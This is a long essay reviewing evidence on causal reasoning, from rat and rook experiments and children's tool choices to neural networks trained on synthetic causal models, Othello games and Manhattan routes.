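In *Rational Rats*, Blaisdell and Waldmann describe a laboratory version of the barometer example, which they published with two colleagues in 2006. They flashed a light at rats for ten seconds, then played a tone on some trials and gave the rats sugar water on others. The light corresponds to air pressure, the tone to the barometer's needle and the sugar water to the storm. The rats also heard a clicking sound while they received sugar water, which made the click a direct signal of food.

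The researchers then tested the rats with a lever they had never seen before. For some rats, pressing it played the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in another chamber that heard the tone at the same moments, but whose own lever did nothing. The researchers counted how often the rats poked their noses into the feeder, as a measure of how strongly they expected food.

Rats that merely heard the tone searched the feeder often, but rats that had produced it searched much less. When other rats were tested with the click, it made no difference who had produced the sound. A causal model predicts both results. A rat that has caused the tone itself has no reason to infer that the light came on, and so no reason to expect food. The click was paired directly with food, so it doesn't matter what caused it. A simple associative account predicts equal searching in every case, because both groups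 had received the same training.

The causal interpretation has a problem even without a rival explanation. The tone and the sugar water never came together in training, so a rat that tracked its experience closely would have learned that the tone meant no sugar water. Blaisdell and Waldmann reply that after a few trials rats usually link two events through a third, and the high rate of searching after the tone supports them.

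A second problem is that the light was off during the test. If the light is the only connection between tone and food, a rat that can see the light is off should not expect food after the tone, whoever produced the tone. Rats seem able to take this into account. In *Rats Distinguish Between Absence of Events and Lack of Information*, rats learned that a sound came before a light, and then that the light came before sugar water. At the test, they searched for sugar water more after that sound than after a control sound if the experimenters had removed the light bulb from the chamber, but not if the bulb was in view and unlit. This result makes it harder to explain why the rats in the 2006 experiment searched for food after the tone at all.

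### Three explanations of the nose pokes

In 2009, Dwyer, Starns and Honey proposed that rats that pressed the lever searched the feeder less because pressing got in the way. They repeated the experiment and got a different pattern. Rats that had produced the click searched less than rats that had only heard it, while for the tone the difference was small and not statistically significant. Blaisdell and Waldmann could not explain why the two laboratories' results differed, but they disputed the proposal. If it were right, more presses should go with fewer nose pokes. They found no reliable relation between the two in their own data or in Dwyer's.

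Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, repeated the tone part of the experiment with 20 rats. The original researchers had measured behaviour in ten-second blocks, starting when the sound began. Bowers and Timberlake recorded every tenth of a second whether each rat was touching the lever, nosing the feeder or standing at the back wall, including before each press.

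They confirmed the main result. Rats spent about 1.3 seconds less at the feeder than their partners during a ten-second sound they had produced. But in the ten seconds before the sound, the same rats had spent about 1.2 seconds more there than their partners. Neither a lowered expectation of food nor interference from the lever predicts this earlier difference, because both would begin only when the rat pressed the lever.

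Bowers and Timberlake explain the pattern by the order of a hungry rat's behavior. The rat explores, then noses around places where it has found food, then grabs and bites anything about the size of prey, including a lever. A rat that grabs the lever has therefore just finished nosing the feeder and is most motivated to eat, whereas its partner hears the sound at an arbitrary moment.

They fitted a model of each explanation to the time the rats spent at the feeder. The lowered-expectation model could not reproduce the peak before the press. In one version of the interference model, the best fit required the press to delay the rats by 14 seconds, although the feeder was only about five centimetres from the lever. The feeding-sequence model fitted well, and it still did better than the others after a penalty for having more adjustable parameters.

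The most telling evidence comes from the partner rats, whose levers did nothing. When they happened to press, their activity at the feeder also peaked, dipped and peaked again. Their presses produced no sound, so reasoning about the cause of a sound cannot explain the dip.

Bowers and Timberlake's replication left out the click, so it did not test why Blaisdell's rats searched as much after a click they had produced themselves as after one they had not. They note that the click and the tone differed in their timing and in how directly the rats had learned to connect them with food, which could itself change behaviour. They also say that the failure of this causal explanation does not show that rats cannot reason about causes. I conclude only that a difference in nose pokes is weak evidence for causal reasoning when the rats were already behaving differently before the sound began.

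### Rooks and the trap tube

An experimenter can also change a causal structure by rebuilding a physical puzzle. In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, the philosopher Marta Halina discusses a 2006 experiment with rooks by Amanda Seed and colleagues. The birds had to get food out of a transparent tube that contained a working trap and a harmless decoy. In tube A, the food could slide over the decoy, while in tube B it fell through the decoy's open bottom to where the bird could reach it.

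Four rooks began with tube A and four with tube B. Seven of the eight learned to get the food, and all seven then solved the other tube. They can't have been following a rule that worked only for one decoy, such as dropping the food into the hole with an open bottom. But the working trap in each tube had a black disc at the bottom, so a bird could have solved both tubes by moving the food away from the disc.

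Seed and colleagues therefore built two more tubes, C and D, in which they turned the old decoys into working traps. The new tubes had no useful visual cue in common, so no single rule about appearances would solve both. Each bird had 20 trials with each tube. Only one of the seven, a rook named Guillem, solved both.

If the researchers had stopped after the second tube, seven rooks would have seemed to reason causally. The later failures suggest that most of the birds had learned something about the disc, or at least something that did not carry over to the new traps. Seed and colleagues suggested only tentatively that Guillem might have understood the features of the task that he could not see. We can learn little about rooks in general from one bird, but his success could show that a rook is capable of such understanding if no simpler explanation fits.

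### Separating what works from what was rewarded

Most tests of tool use can't distinguish a subject that understands how a tool works from one that repeats whatever brought a reward, because both will choose the same tool. A rook that avoids the trap, for instance, also gets the food. Loissel, Cheke and Clayton (2018), in *Exploring the relative contributions of reward-history and functionality information*, give the example of a metal hammer that fails on a bent nail and an inflatable one that succeeds because somebody has already drilled a large hole. Someone who had watched closely would still choose the metal hammer for the next nail, but someone who went by results would choose the inflatable one.

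They built this idea into a task based on Aesop's fable of the crow that drops stones into a pitcher to raise the water. They tested 184 children aged 4 to 11, who had to bring a floating token within reach of a magnet on a string and could exchange it for stickers. Solid objects raised the water, while floating or hollow ones hardly did. Each child tried four combinations:

| Objects | Container | Child gets the token? |
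|---|---|---|
| Solid | Ordinary | Yes |
| Solid | Leaks, or traps the token in an inner tube | No |
| Floating or hollow | The experimenter adds water or lowers the rim | Yes |
| Floating or hollow | Ordinary | No |

The children then saw a new, ordinary container and chose objects to use in it later. They made six choices, one for each pairing of the four kinds of object, and did not learn the results until they had finished. The most informative choice was between solid objects that had failed and floating or hollow ones that had succeeded.

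The four-year-olds' choices were indistinguishable from guessing. Function became more important with age, and from age ten a rule that used only function fitted the choices better than any of the four alternatives. But Loissel and colleagues found that only 18% of the seven-year-olds, 42% of the nine-year-olds and 38% of those aged ten or more made choices that matched this rule at least 95% of the time. Adults also make mistakes when researchers reword a causal problem, so perfect consistency would be too strict a requirement for causal understanding.

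The paper's abstract states that children never significantly used reward history, but its results make this doubtful. In most age groups from five up, the children's choices matched a rule based only on reward more often than chance. Choosing by function alone would not produce this result, because a child who did so would match the reward rule only half the time. The two rules agree on one of the four relevant choices and conflict on another, and the remaining two are between objects that work equally well. Reward therefore seems to have had some influence even on children who were learning how the objects worked.

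### Associative learning without a fixed limit

Seed tried to exclude simple rules one at a time until causal reasoning was the only explanation left. Halina argues that this cannot work, because a sufficiently powerful associative learner could pass all the tests. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call such a capacity unlimited associative learning. Animals with this capacity can link new combinations of features, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka believe almost all vertebrates have it.

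A learner that can associate any two things needs a way to ignore most of what it encounters. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that it constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its errors, giving more weight to errors from reliable signals. Halina applies this to the trap tube. Young members of the crow family spend much of their time handling objects. Solid things never pass through other solid things, and unsupported things fall, but barriers come in all colours. A bird that learns from reliable signals will therefore learn about solidity and support more readily than about colour. It can then apply what it has learned to tubes that look different, as Guillem did.

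This explains why one rook succeeded but leaves open why the other six failed, since they too had handled solid objects all their lives. Halina mentions that the apparatus may be too unlike anything rooks meet in nature, which is possible but could explain nearly any failure.

This explanation may no longer be a rival to the causal one, because it depends on an internal model that can include hidden variables and that the animal applies to new situations. Halina herself raises the objection that theories of this kind are already well known as accounts of how animals learn causal models. A rook that could use one internal model of solid barriers for every tube, including rebuilt ones, would have an organised causal representation of that small part of physics, even if it had acquired the representation through associative learning.

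Artificial intelligence now provides many examples of the same separation. In his June 2026 paper, Rothschild points out that very different systems learn by correcting errors on individual examples. A language model predicts a missing word, an image generator predicts the noise added to a picture, and a game-playing program predicts how promising a position will turn out to be. This fits the old associationist ideas that one mechanism does most of the learning in every domain and that it works by small corrections. It also greatly weakens the traditional objection that such a mechanism cannot produce sophisticated thought.

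But Rothschild stresses that the mechanism's successes depend on architectures that go far beyond what the classical associationists imagined. For example, suppose food follows the light alone or the tone alone, but never the two together. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule the strengths of the cues add up, so if each predicts food by itself, the pair must predict it twice as strongly. Training can't fix this unless somebody adds a separate cue for the combination. A network with a layer of units between input and output can learn the exception without that added cue, through the same kind of error correction.

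Rothschild's conclusion about people applies only if AI systems turn out to be useful models of human learning. His point that associative training can produce systems that are not associative does not depend on this condition.

### Errors as evidence

Halina's remedy is to stop treating associative learning as a null hypothesis, the default that stands until somebody refutes it. A null hypothesis in statistics is usually the claim that there is no effect, whereas associative learning is a positive claim about what causes a behaviour, and she thinks researchers should weigh it against other claims on the evidence. Associative learning does have one advantage, because it is widespread and related species tend to share mechanisms, but this favours it only over the particular alternatives that somebody has considered. She cites Alex Taylor and colleagues, who warn against going straight from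 ruling out association to inferring humanlike reasoning. Guillem, for instance, might have understood that solid objects block one another without understanding gravity.

Taylor and colleagues propose signature testing, which compares a system's errors, biases and limits with those each hypothesis predicts. A pass or fail mark discards most of this information. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* describes capuchin monkeys that solved a trap tube only after long trial and error and kept making characteristic mistakes. Some chimpanzees picked the correct end of the tube almost immediately. A count of eventual successes would understate this difference.

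Backward blocking gives a numerical example of how the approach could work. Suppose a causal reasoner knows that food comes only if at least one cue produces it, and initially gives each cue a 50% chance of being a cause. After the light and tone together have brought food, three equally likely possibilities remain: only the light works, only the tone works, or both do. The probability that the tone is a cause is therefore 2/3. It falls back to 1/2 if the light alone then brings food, and rises to 1 if the light alone brings nothing, because the tone must then be the cause.

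The Van Hamme–Wasserman learner also moves in the right direction both times. But with the rates used above, the tone's strength falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or rises to 0.75, the same distance either way, while the causal reasoner's estimate rises twice as far as it falls. If we also tell both learners at the start that only one cue in ten produces food, the causal reasoner's estimate for the tone drops from 0.53 to 0.10 when the light produces food on its own. The associative rule has no term for this base rate, so its results stay the same as before. Researchers have since given language-model agents similar puzzles, in which some objects switch on a machine.

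Signatures are not conclusive either, because someone could adjust the learning rates to match the asymmetry or add a rule about rare causes. But each adjustment has to fit a pattern of several numbers, which is much harder than explaining why the tone's value fell.

### Predictions from both sides

Researchers who favour causal models have complained that associative explanations tend to come after the results. One reply is for both sides to state their predictions in advance. Dominic Dwyer, who had argued that the rats were busy with the lever, and Michael Waldmann, who had co-authored the original lever experiment, did this together in *Beyond the information (not) given* (2016). They first set out what they thought separated their theories. In an associative theory, the animal learns only from the events it has experienced, and the links it forms between them are neither true nor false.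 In a causal-model theory, the animal treats its experience as incomplete evidence about the world, so it can be uncertain whether something happened.

Their test case was an experiment that Waldmann and other colleagues had published in 2012. Rats learned that a light came before sugar water, which a small mechanical dipper lifted into the feeder. The researchers then kept showing the light but left the dipper empty, and for some rats they covered the feeder with a metal plate. When they took the plate away, these rats searched more after the light than rats that had been able to check the empty feeder. On the causal interpretation, a rat that could not look inside had no evidence that the sugar water had stopped coming.

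Dwyer and Waldmann proposed three associative explanations. First, while the plate blocks the feeder, rats cannot practise staying away from it, so the old response may survive. Second, removing the plate makes the chamber more like the one in which the rats first learned. Third, these rats had never encountered the dipper without sugar water, so the dipper itself may still have been rewarding. At the test it moved again after each light, which could have revived their interest.

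The proposed experiment was to keep the dipper still after training. If the plate worked by making the rats uncertain, or if the response-survival explanation is right, the rats should still search more, at least on the first few trials. But if the moving dipper revived the response or made the chamber seem familiar, the plate's effect should shrink or disappear.

Gasalla, Figueroa and colleagues, including Dwyer and Waldmann, ran the test in *Beyond the Information (Not) Given* (2024). They analysed 86 rats across two experiments. When the dipper kept moving, the plate had its usual effect. When the dipper stayed still, rats whose feeder had been covered did not differ significantly from rats whose feeder had not. In the second experiment, the dipper moved only during the final test for some rats, and they searched about as much as rats for which it had moved throughout. These results matched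 the associative predictions based on the dipper.

The team nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The rats might have learned that the light brings sugar water through the dipper, in which case a motionless dipper would give them a good reason not to search. Dwyer and Waldmann had conceded in advance that either side could revise its account afterwards, and this time the causal side needed to revise its own.

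One finding is also hard for the revised causal model to explain. On the first trial of the test, a rat sees the light and responds before it can find out whether the dipper will move. If the plate had preserved the rat's expectation of sugar water, the rat should already search more on that trial. In the 32 rats whose dipper moved throughout, Gasalla and colleagues found no difference between the covered and uncovered groups on the first trial, but a clear difference over the later trials. This was an extra analysis with only one such trial per rat, so it is not decisive. For a stronger test, causal theorists would have to say beforehand whether the rats' model includes the dipper and how much the rats should search before it moves.

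## Networks trained on data from a known causal model

A researcher can write down a structural causal model and use it to generate all the data for a neural network trained from scratch. This avoids a problem in the trap-tube experiments, where the rooks had handled solid objects all their lives and nobody could say exactly which associations they brought to the test. The researcher can use the model to calculate the right answer for any intervention, including those the network has never encountered. She can also leave chosen facts out of the training data and check whether the network works them out.

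### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could learn to run experiments from records of another agent's experiments. Each record involved five variables, A to E, whose causal graph changed from one record to the next. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions.

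The researchers excluded from training every graph in which D affects E, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated in training, because some graphs gave them a common cause. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had learned the rule "to raise E, act on something other than D" would have chosen wrongly every time D was the best variable to act on. The trained agent earned close to the maximum reward. It also matched the expert's choices more often than four simpler rules did, two based on correlations and two based on whichever single experiment had moved the goal furthest or highest.

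The training records contained many interventions, and the agent also intervened during the test. Agents that could only observe the variables did much worse, as we would expect from the causal hierarchy theorem. The original training set covered 1,277 graph structures. Agents trained on only 428 structures handled the new link less well, and those trained on 195 handled it poorly.

So the agent could use a causal link that had never occurred in its training. It could have done this without representing the graph, because it needed only each variable's total effect on the goal, which its own experiments had just measured. It must have used a better method than copying its best single result, perhaps one that allowed for noise.

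### Counterfactuals about 59,049 causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, gave a network harder questions and no chance to experiment. Each of their causal models has four variables, and computes each variable as

V_j := w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i + U_j

where the sum runs over the earlier variables, w_jj is a constant and U_j is noise. Every w is −1, 0 or 1. With six possible links and four constants, this gives 3^10 = 59,049 models, each with an arbitrary four-letter name.

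The researchers turned the models into two kinds of text. A data string gives a model's name, up to two interventions, and one noisy sample of all four variables. An inference string contains a counterfactual question and its answer. The question gives the model's name, one or two observed values, and up to two interventions. The answer gives the exact mean and standard deviation that each variable would have had in that same case. Separate markers distinguish imposed values from observed ones.

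For example, suppose V2 is V1 plus noise, and in one case V1 was 1 and V2 was 3. The noise was therefore 2, so if V1 had been −2, V2 would have been 0. A network that had learned only the average results of interventions would output −2.

The training text included data strings but no inference strings for 1,000 of the models, chosen at random. The network, a 12-layer transformer, learned to predict the next token in about 350 million strings. On counterfactual questions about these 1,000 models, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 0.017 for the other models. Since numbers in the strings have one decimal place, this equals being off by 0.1 on about one answer in six.

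The paper compares the network with a weak baseline, which gives the same average answer to every question and is off by 2.237. It doesn't score a stronger associative learner that stores the average outcome of each intervention in each model, which it could learn from the data strings. But a rule that was off by 2 on just one question in a hundred would have a larger average error than the network.

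The training text contained interventions for every model and correct counterfactual answers for most of them. The result is compatible with the proof that factual data do not determine counterfactuals, because the inference strings supplied the missing assumption that noise is additive in every model. The network only had to apply counterfactual inference to the models whose counterfactual answers were absent from the training text.

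### Why a held-out combination is stronger evidence

An ordinary test holds out single examples. By the end of training, the network had processed about 3,000 inference strings for each ordinary model, so a new question about one of those models resembles many old ones. The network could answer it by interpolating between stored answers, and a perfect score would show little more than that it had stored enough answers about each model to do so.

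There was no such table for the 1,000 held-out models. The network could learn their weights only from data strings and counterfactual inference only from other models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it must have combined the two. This is good evidence of reuse across tasks, one of the requirements for an organised causal representation.

Each held-out model has 20 neighbours that differ from it in a single weight, and nearly all of them had inference strings. The network might therefore have copied the answers for the neighbour with the most similar data. Those answers would be wrong whenever the differing weight mattered, often by 1 or more, so the small average error makes this explanation unlikely. If the researchers had scored only the sign of each answer, they might not have been able to distinguish copying from causal inference.

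Random selection also means that every individual weight in the held-out models appeared in other models during training. Lampinen and colleagues set a harder test in this respect by removing one causal link from the training data entirely.

### Reading and editing the weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear decoders to read each weight from the network's internal state just after it had processed a model's name. From about the fifth layer, the decoders identified many weights more often than the 33% expected from guessing. They identified the constant for V1 almost perfectly, the link from V1 to V2 at best 76% of the time, and the constant for V4 at best 50%. The network's own answers could hardly have been so accurate without information about all ten weights, so the decoders probably missed some of what it represented.

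A network may not use a weight to produce its answers even if a decoder can read that weight from its internal state. To test this, the researchers adjusted the internal state until the decoder read the link from V1 to V2 as 1 instead of 0, a method adapted from work on a network trained on Othello moves. In their example, the network's answers changed to match those of the altered causal model. This comes closer to showing a causal representation, because changing one part produced the right changes in the output. However, this was a single edit in the third layer, where the decoder identified this weight only 40% of the time, so many more successful edits are needed to support the result.

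### When effects help to predict their causes

Butkus and Kriegeskorte labelled every intervention, whereas Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, studied transformers trained on samples from one fixed causal graph without interventions. Each variable takes the value set by its direct causes, except that its sign flips with some probability, such as 10%.

Suppose a variable's causes give it a value of 1, but its recorded value has a 10% chance of being flipped to −1. The variable has one effect, which copies the recorded value but also has a 10% chance of being flipped. The best prediction from the causes alone is 0.8, which has a mean squared error of 0.36 against the recorded value and 0.04 against the unflipped value. A predictor that also uses the effect predicts 0.98 when the effect is 1 and 0 when it is −1. Its error falls to 0.22 against the recorded value but rises to 0.18 against the unflipped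 value.

Training rewards accuracy on recorded values, so it favours the predictor that uses the effect. Arpit proves that this happens whenever effects can appear before the variable in the text, and the behaviour of trained transformers was consistent with the theorem. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) reports a similar difference between predictive accuracy and causal accuracy. In its 2,695 training runs, nonlinear networks predicted much better than linear ones but matched the causal structure no better.

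Arpit treats reliance on effects as a failure to learn causal prediction. Whether it is a failure depends on the question, because someone who knew the whole graph and wanted to guess the target's recorded value would use its effects too. Like other shortcuts of this kind, relying on an effect does harm only when something other than the target sets that effect, and the training data had no such examples. Arpit's remedy is to add samples in which everything except the direct causes takes altered values while the target stays the same.

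### When the correlation has the wrong sign

In the strongest test of this kind, an associative learner gets the direction of the effect wrong. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built worlds in which a hidden variable raises X and lowers Y, so that high X goes with low Y in ordinary records even though forcing X up would raise Y. Xun trained small transformers from scratch to read a few records from a world and predict Y after an intervention on X. The networks in the table differed in the kind of records they received, both in training and in the test on 50 worlds.

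| Records supplied with the question | Right direction | No clear effect | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

A learner that copied the sign of the correlation would reverse nearly all 50. Failure with observations alone is not surprising, because the records do not reveal the hidden variable. The mixed case is more informative, because the network's input included relevant interventions and it still often followed the correlation. When Xun erased the observations from this network's input, without retraining it, the network got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. It had learned to use interventions, but the observations overrode them. Most of its training questions concerned pairs of variables with no hidden common cause, so following the correlation had usually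 given the right answer.

The 41 correct answers don't show that the network could tell the direction of an effect, because X raised Y in all 50 worlds. A network that always predicted a positive effect would have scored 50. Xun discovered the problem by testing the networks on CLadder, a set of textbook causal problems. On 27 problems with negative effects, the network trained only with interventions gave the wrong sign 24 times. Xun then retrained it on worlds with effects of both signs. In worlds like those in its training, its predicted effects now averaged about 0.74 of the true ones, so it was getting the direction from the interventions. On CLadder, it was still biased towards positive answers.

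Researchers can also overestimate how much interventions in the training data help. Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, tried to read causal graphs from the weights of networks that predict time series. Adding interventional data seemed to give their method a large advantage over standard regression, but about 60% of that advantage came from having a larger dataset. The rest depended on interventions that gave a variable a new random value at every step. It disappeared when they held the variable constant, as the standard definition of an intervention requires.

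### Teaching a language model an invented world

These networks were trained only on artificial data. A 2026 benchmark, *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, instead starts with language models already trained on ordinary text. It generates a world with a known causal graph and Boolean rules, in which every variable is true or false, and describes cases from that world in words. The researchers fine-tune a model on these descriptions, so it learns the facts through training, as it learned its other knowledge. Because the world is invented, the model can't have learned the answers from the web.

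The benchmark tests simple prediction, association and intervention separately. An associative learner could answer the association questions correctly and still fail the intervention questions, as it would in the barometer example. A single score would hide this difference.

The fine-tuned models learned individual causal rules and handled changed distributions if their training had included some examples from them. But they did poorly at joining familiar rules into new chains, handling new arrangements of a scenario, and carrying knowledge from one kind of task to another. For example, a model might learn that a key opens a valve and that the valve starts a pump, yet fail when asked whether the key starts the pump. The benchmark therefore breaks the pairing of facts and question types in training. The researchers varied this mixture to find out which examples produced which abilities, so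 the models trained on interventions in some conditions but not in others. They conclude that the models store local causal information but lack an accurate causal model of the world.

This seems to conflict with the result of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, whose network used what it had learned from data strings to answer counterfactual questions almost perfectly. The most likely explanation is that their network was trained on both tasks across 58,049 causal models that all worked the same way, so a general method worked better than any table of answers could have. A language model trained on one invented world can reduce its training error by memorising each rule separately. Lampinen and colleagues found weaker generalisation with fewer graphs, which fits this explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it by fine-tuning language models on thousands of such worlds.

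### From small worlds to the web

The experiments refute the claim that next-token prediction can never produce a usable causal model, but they don't show that training on web text produces one. In the counterfactual experiment, the network had a complete list of four variables, markers for every intervention, and thousands of samples in which the researchers chose the interventions at random. Web text has no fixed list of variables. It often doesn't make clear whether someone set a value or observed it, and the people it describes, like the harbour keeper with his barometer, seldom intervene at random. It also mixes observations with reports of interventions, the combination that led to errors in Xun's networks.

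Failures in small worlds don't necessarily carry over either. The benchmark paper attributes the better scores of language models elsewhere to their large and diverse training data. Web text also contains explanations, which can help. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a game in which it had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four worked examples involving two of these features, it could solve games that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

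The method is hard to apply to a model trained on the web. Butkus and Kriegeskorte knew that their 1,000 models had no inference strings because they had written every string themselves. Nobody can check trillions of words for every paraphrase of a causal question, so a tester who believes that a combination is new may have missed it in the training data.

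## Networks trained on maps, board games and orbits

Board games, city streets and planetary motion each have a state, the present facts that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of the pieces. A network trained only on lists of moves might predict the next move by tracking the board, or by learning which moves tend to follow which. Researchers know the rules of these worlds exactly, as they do with an invented causal graph. But the training sequences are closer to web text, because they contain only ordinary moves, turns or positions, with no list of variables or markers for interventions. Tracking the state is only part of having a causal model, but a network must do it to predict the effect of rearranging the board or blocking a road.

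### The board inside an Othello network

Two Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the state of the board, because a disc can change colour several times after it is placed.

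In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, with no information about the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained another network on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible first moves. This network's error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02%, so memory for whole games cannot explain the result.

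The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal state. The best probes, which had a hidden layer, misread 1.7% of squares, or about one per board, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Simpler probes that used only weighted sums misread more than 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that weighted sums were more than 99% accurate if the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty". The earlier simple probes had failed because they were trained to read colour, but the network predicts moves for both players in turn, so whose disc it is matters more.

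Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, compares the network to a crow that listens to games through a window and calls out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on the windowsill laid out in a grid that matches the board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

Li and colleagues adjusted the network's internal state until the probe's output changed for one square. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have drawn on unedited information. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The original predictions contained 2.68 errors per position when compared with those moves, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to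 0.06. The results on unreachable boards are the best evidence that the network works out legal moves from its internal board, because no sequence of moves in its training could have led to those boards.

### Many local rules

An eight-layer network has too few steps of computation to follow an Othello game of up to 60 moves as a person can, by applying the same capture rule after every move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that earlier researchers had found in OthelloGPT. If a player has just played A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron shifts the network's internal representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule covers only one stretch of one row and ignores the colours of the discs, so the neuron sometimes makes the wrong change and other neurons have to correct it.

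Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicted its neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

They then switched off the neurons whose rules covered one particular way of making a move on a chosen square legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions that fitted the rule, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line of discs made the same move legal. These neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but the network usually has other ways of reaching the same prediction. More than half of the layer's neurons fitted no simple rule, and Singh and colleagues think many of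 them take part in more distributed computations.

Local rules are compatible with an internal board, since the network can use some rules to compute the board and others to find the legal moves. They are less promising as an organised causal representation, in which a change to one part must change the rest as the causal rules require. If the game no longer allowed diagonal captures, a program with one general capture rule would need one edit, but the network would need separate changes to many neurons. A large set of local rules can predict ordinary games almost perfectly and still fail in situations that are rare in training.

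### Legal turns on an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such failures in networks trained on routes through Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

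Nearly all the directions the networks predicted were legal. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination, and a probe recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

Producing legal next steps is weak evidence that a network tracks the state. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A machine that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. Two states may also allow the same next steps and differ only in what they allow many steps later.

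The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different states, so the network should allow different continuations. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

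| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns forced | Valid routes, 10% forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest under simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns, so at a 1% detour rate, roughly a third of routes would contain at least one detour. The network trained on those shortest routes failed about a third of the time, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

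The researchers also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks. They used Manhattan's real streets and added new ones only when a route required them. The resulting map had streets whose directions didn't match their labels and streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. The map they drew from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors in following a correct map do not explain the network's routes.

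Yet this network handled detours well, and 97% of its routes were valid even when half of the turns were forced. A map that counts as incoherent by this method can evidently be good enough for navigation. The compression test is also very strict. It samples 30 continuations, and the network fails if even one turn in any of them is acceptable after one route but not the other. With continuations of about 40 turns, a network with an independent 1-in-1,700 chance of error on each turn would fail about half the time.

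The same tests gave opposite results for two Othello networks from Li's experiments. The one trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 and kept making legal moves after detours. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and when random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, only 5% of its games stayed legal. Strong players and sensible drivers rarely get into odd positions, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of what to do there. However, the random datasets were also far larger than the others, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole difference.

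### Judging a network by how it learns

These tests examine a network on the task it was trained for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, instead examine how it learns new tasks. A few examples are always compatible with many general rules, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some of these rules over others. A network that has learned to think of Othello in terms of boards should, when it learns something new about a few games, extend it to other games with the same board. The paper's inductive bias probe works as follows:

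1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset, and record its outputs for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and compare the outputs across all the repetitions.

For the lattice and Othello tasks, the researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Since the labels are arbitrary, they did not score the outputs as right or wrong. They used two measures of whether the outputs followed the states:

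Respecting state = the share of same-state pairs that get the same output

Distinguishing state = 1 − the share of different-state pairs that get the same output

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line, where R moves it one step to the right and S leaves it where it is. The inputs R and RS both end at position 2, while RR and RSR both end at position 3. Suppose that four rounds of fine-tuning give these outputs:

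| Round | R (position 2) | RS (position 2) | RR (position 3) | RSR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each round has two same-state pairs, which makes eight comparisons in all. The outputs agree in six of them, so the network scores 0.75 for respecting state. Each round also has four different-state pairs, which makes sixteen comparisons in all. The outputs differ in eight of them, so the network scores 0.5 for distinguishing state.

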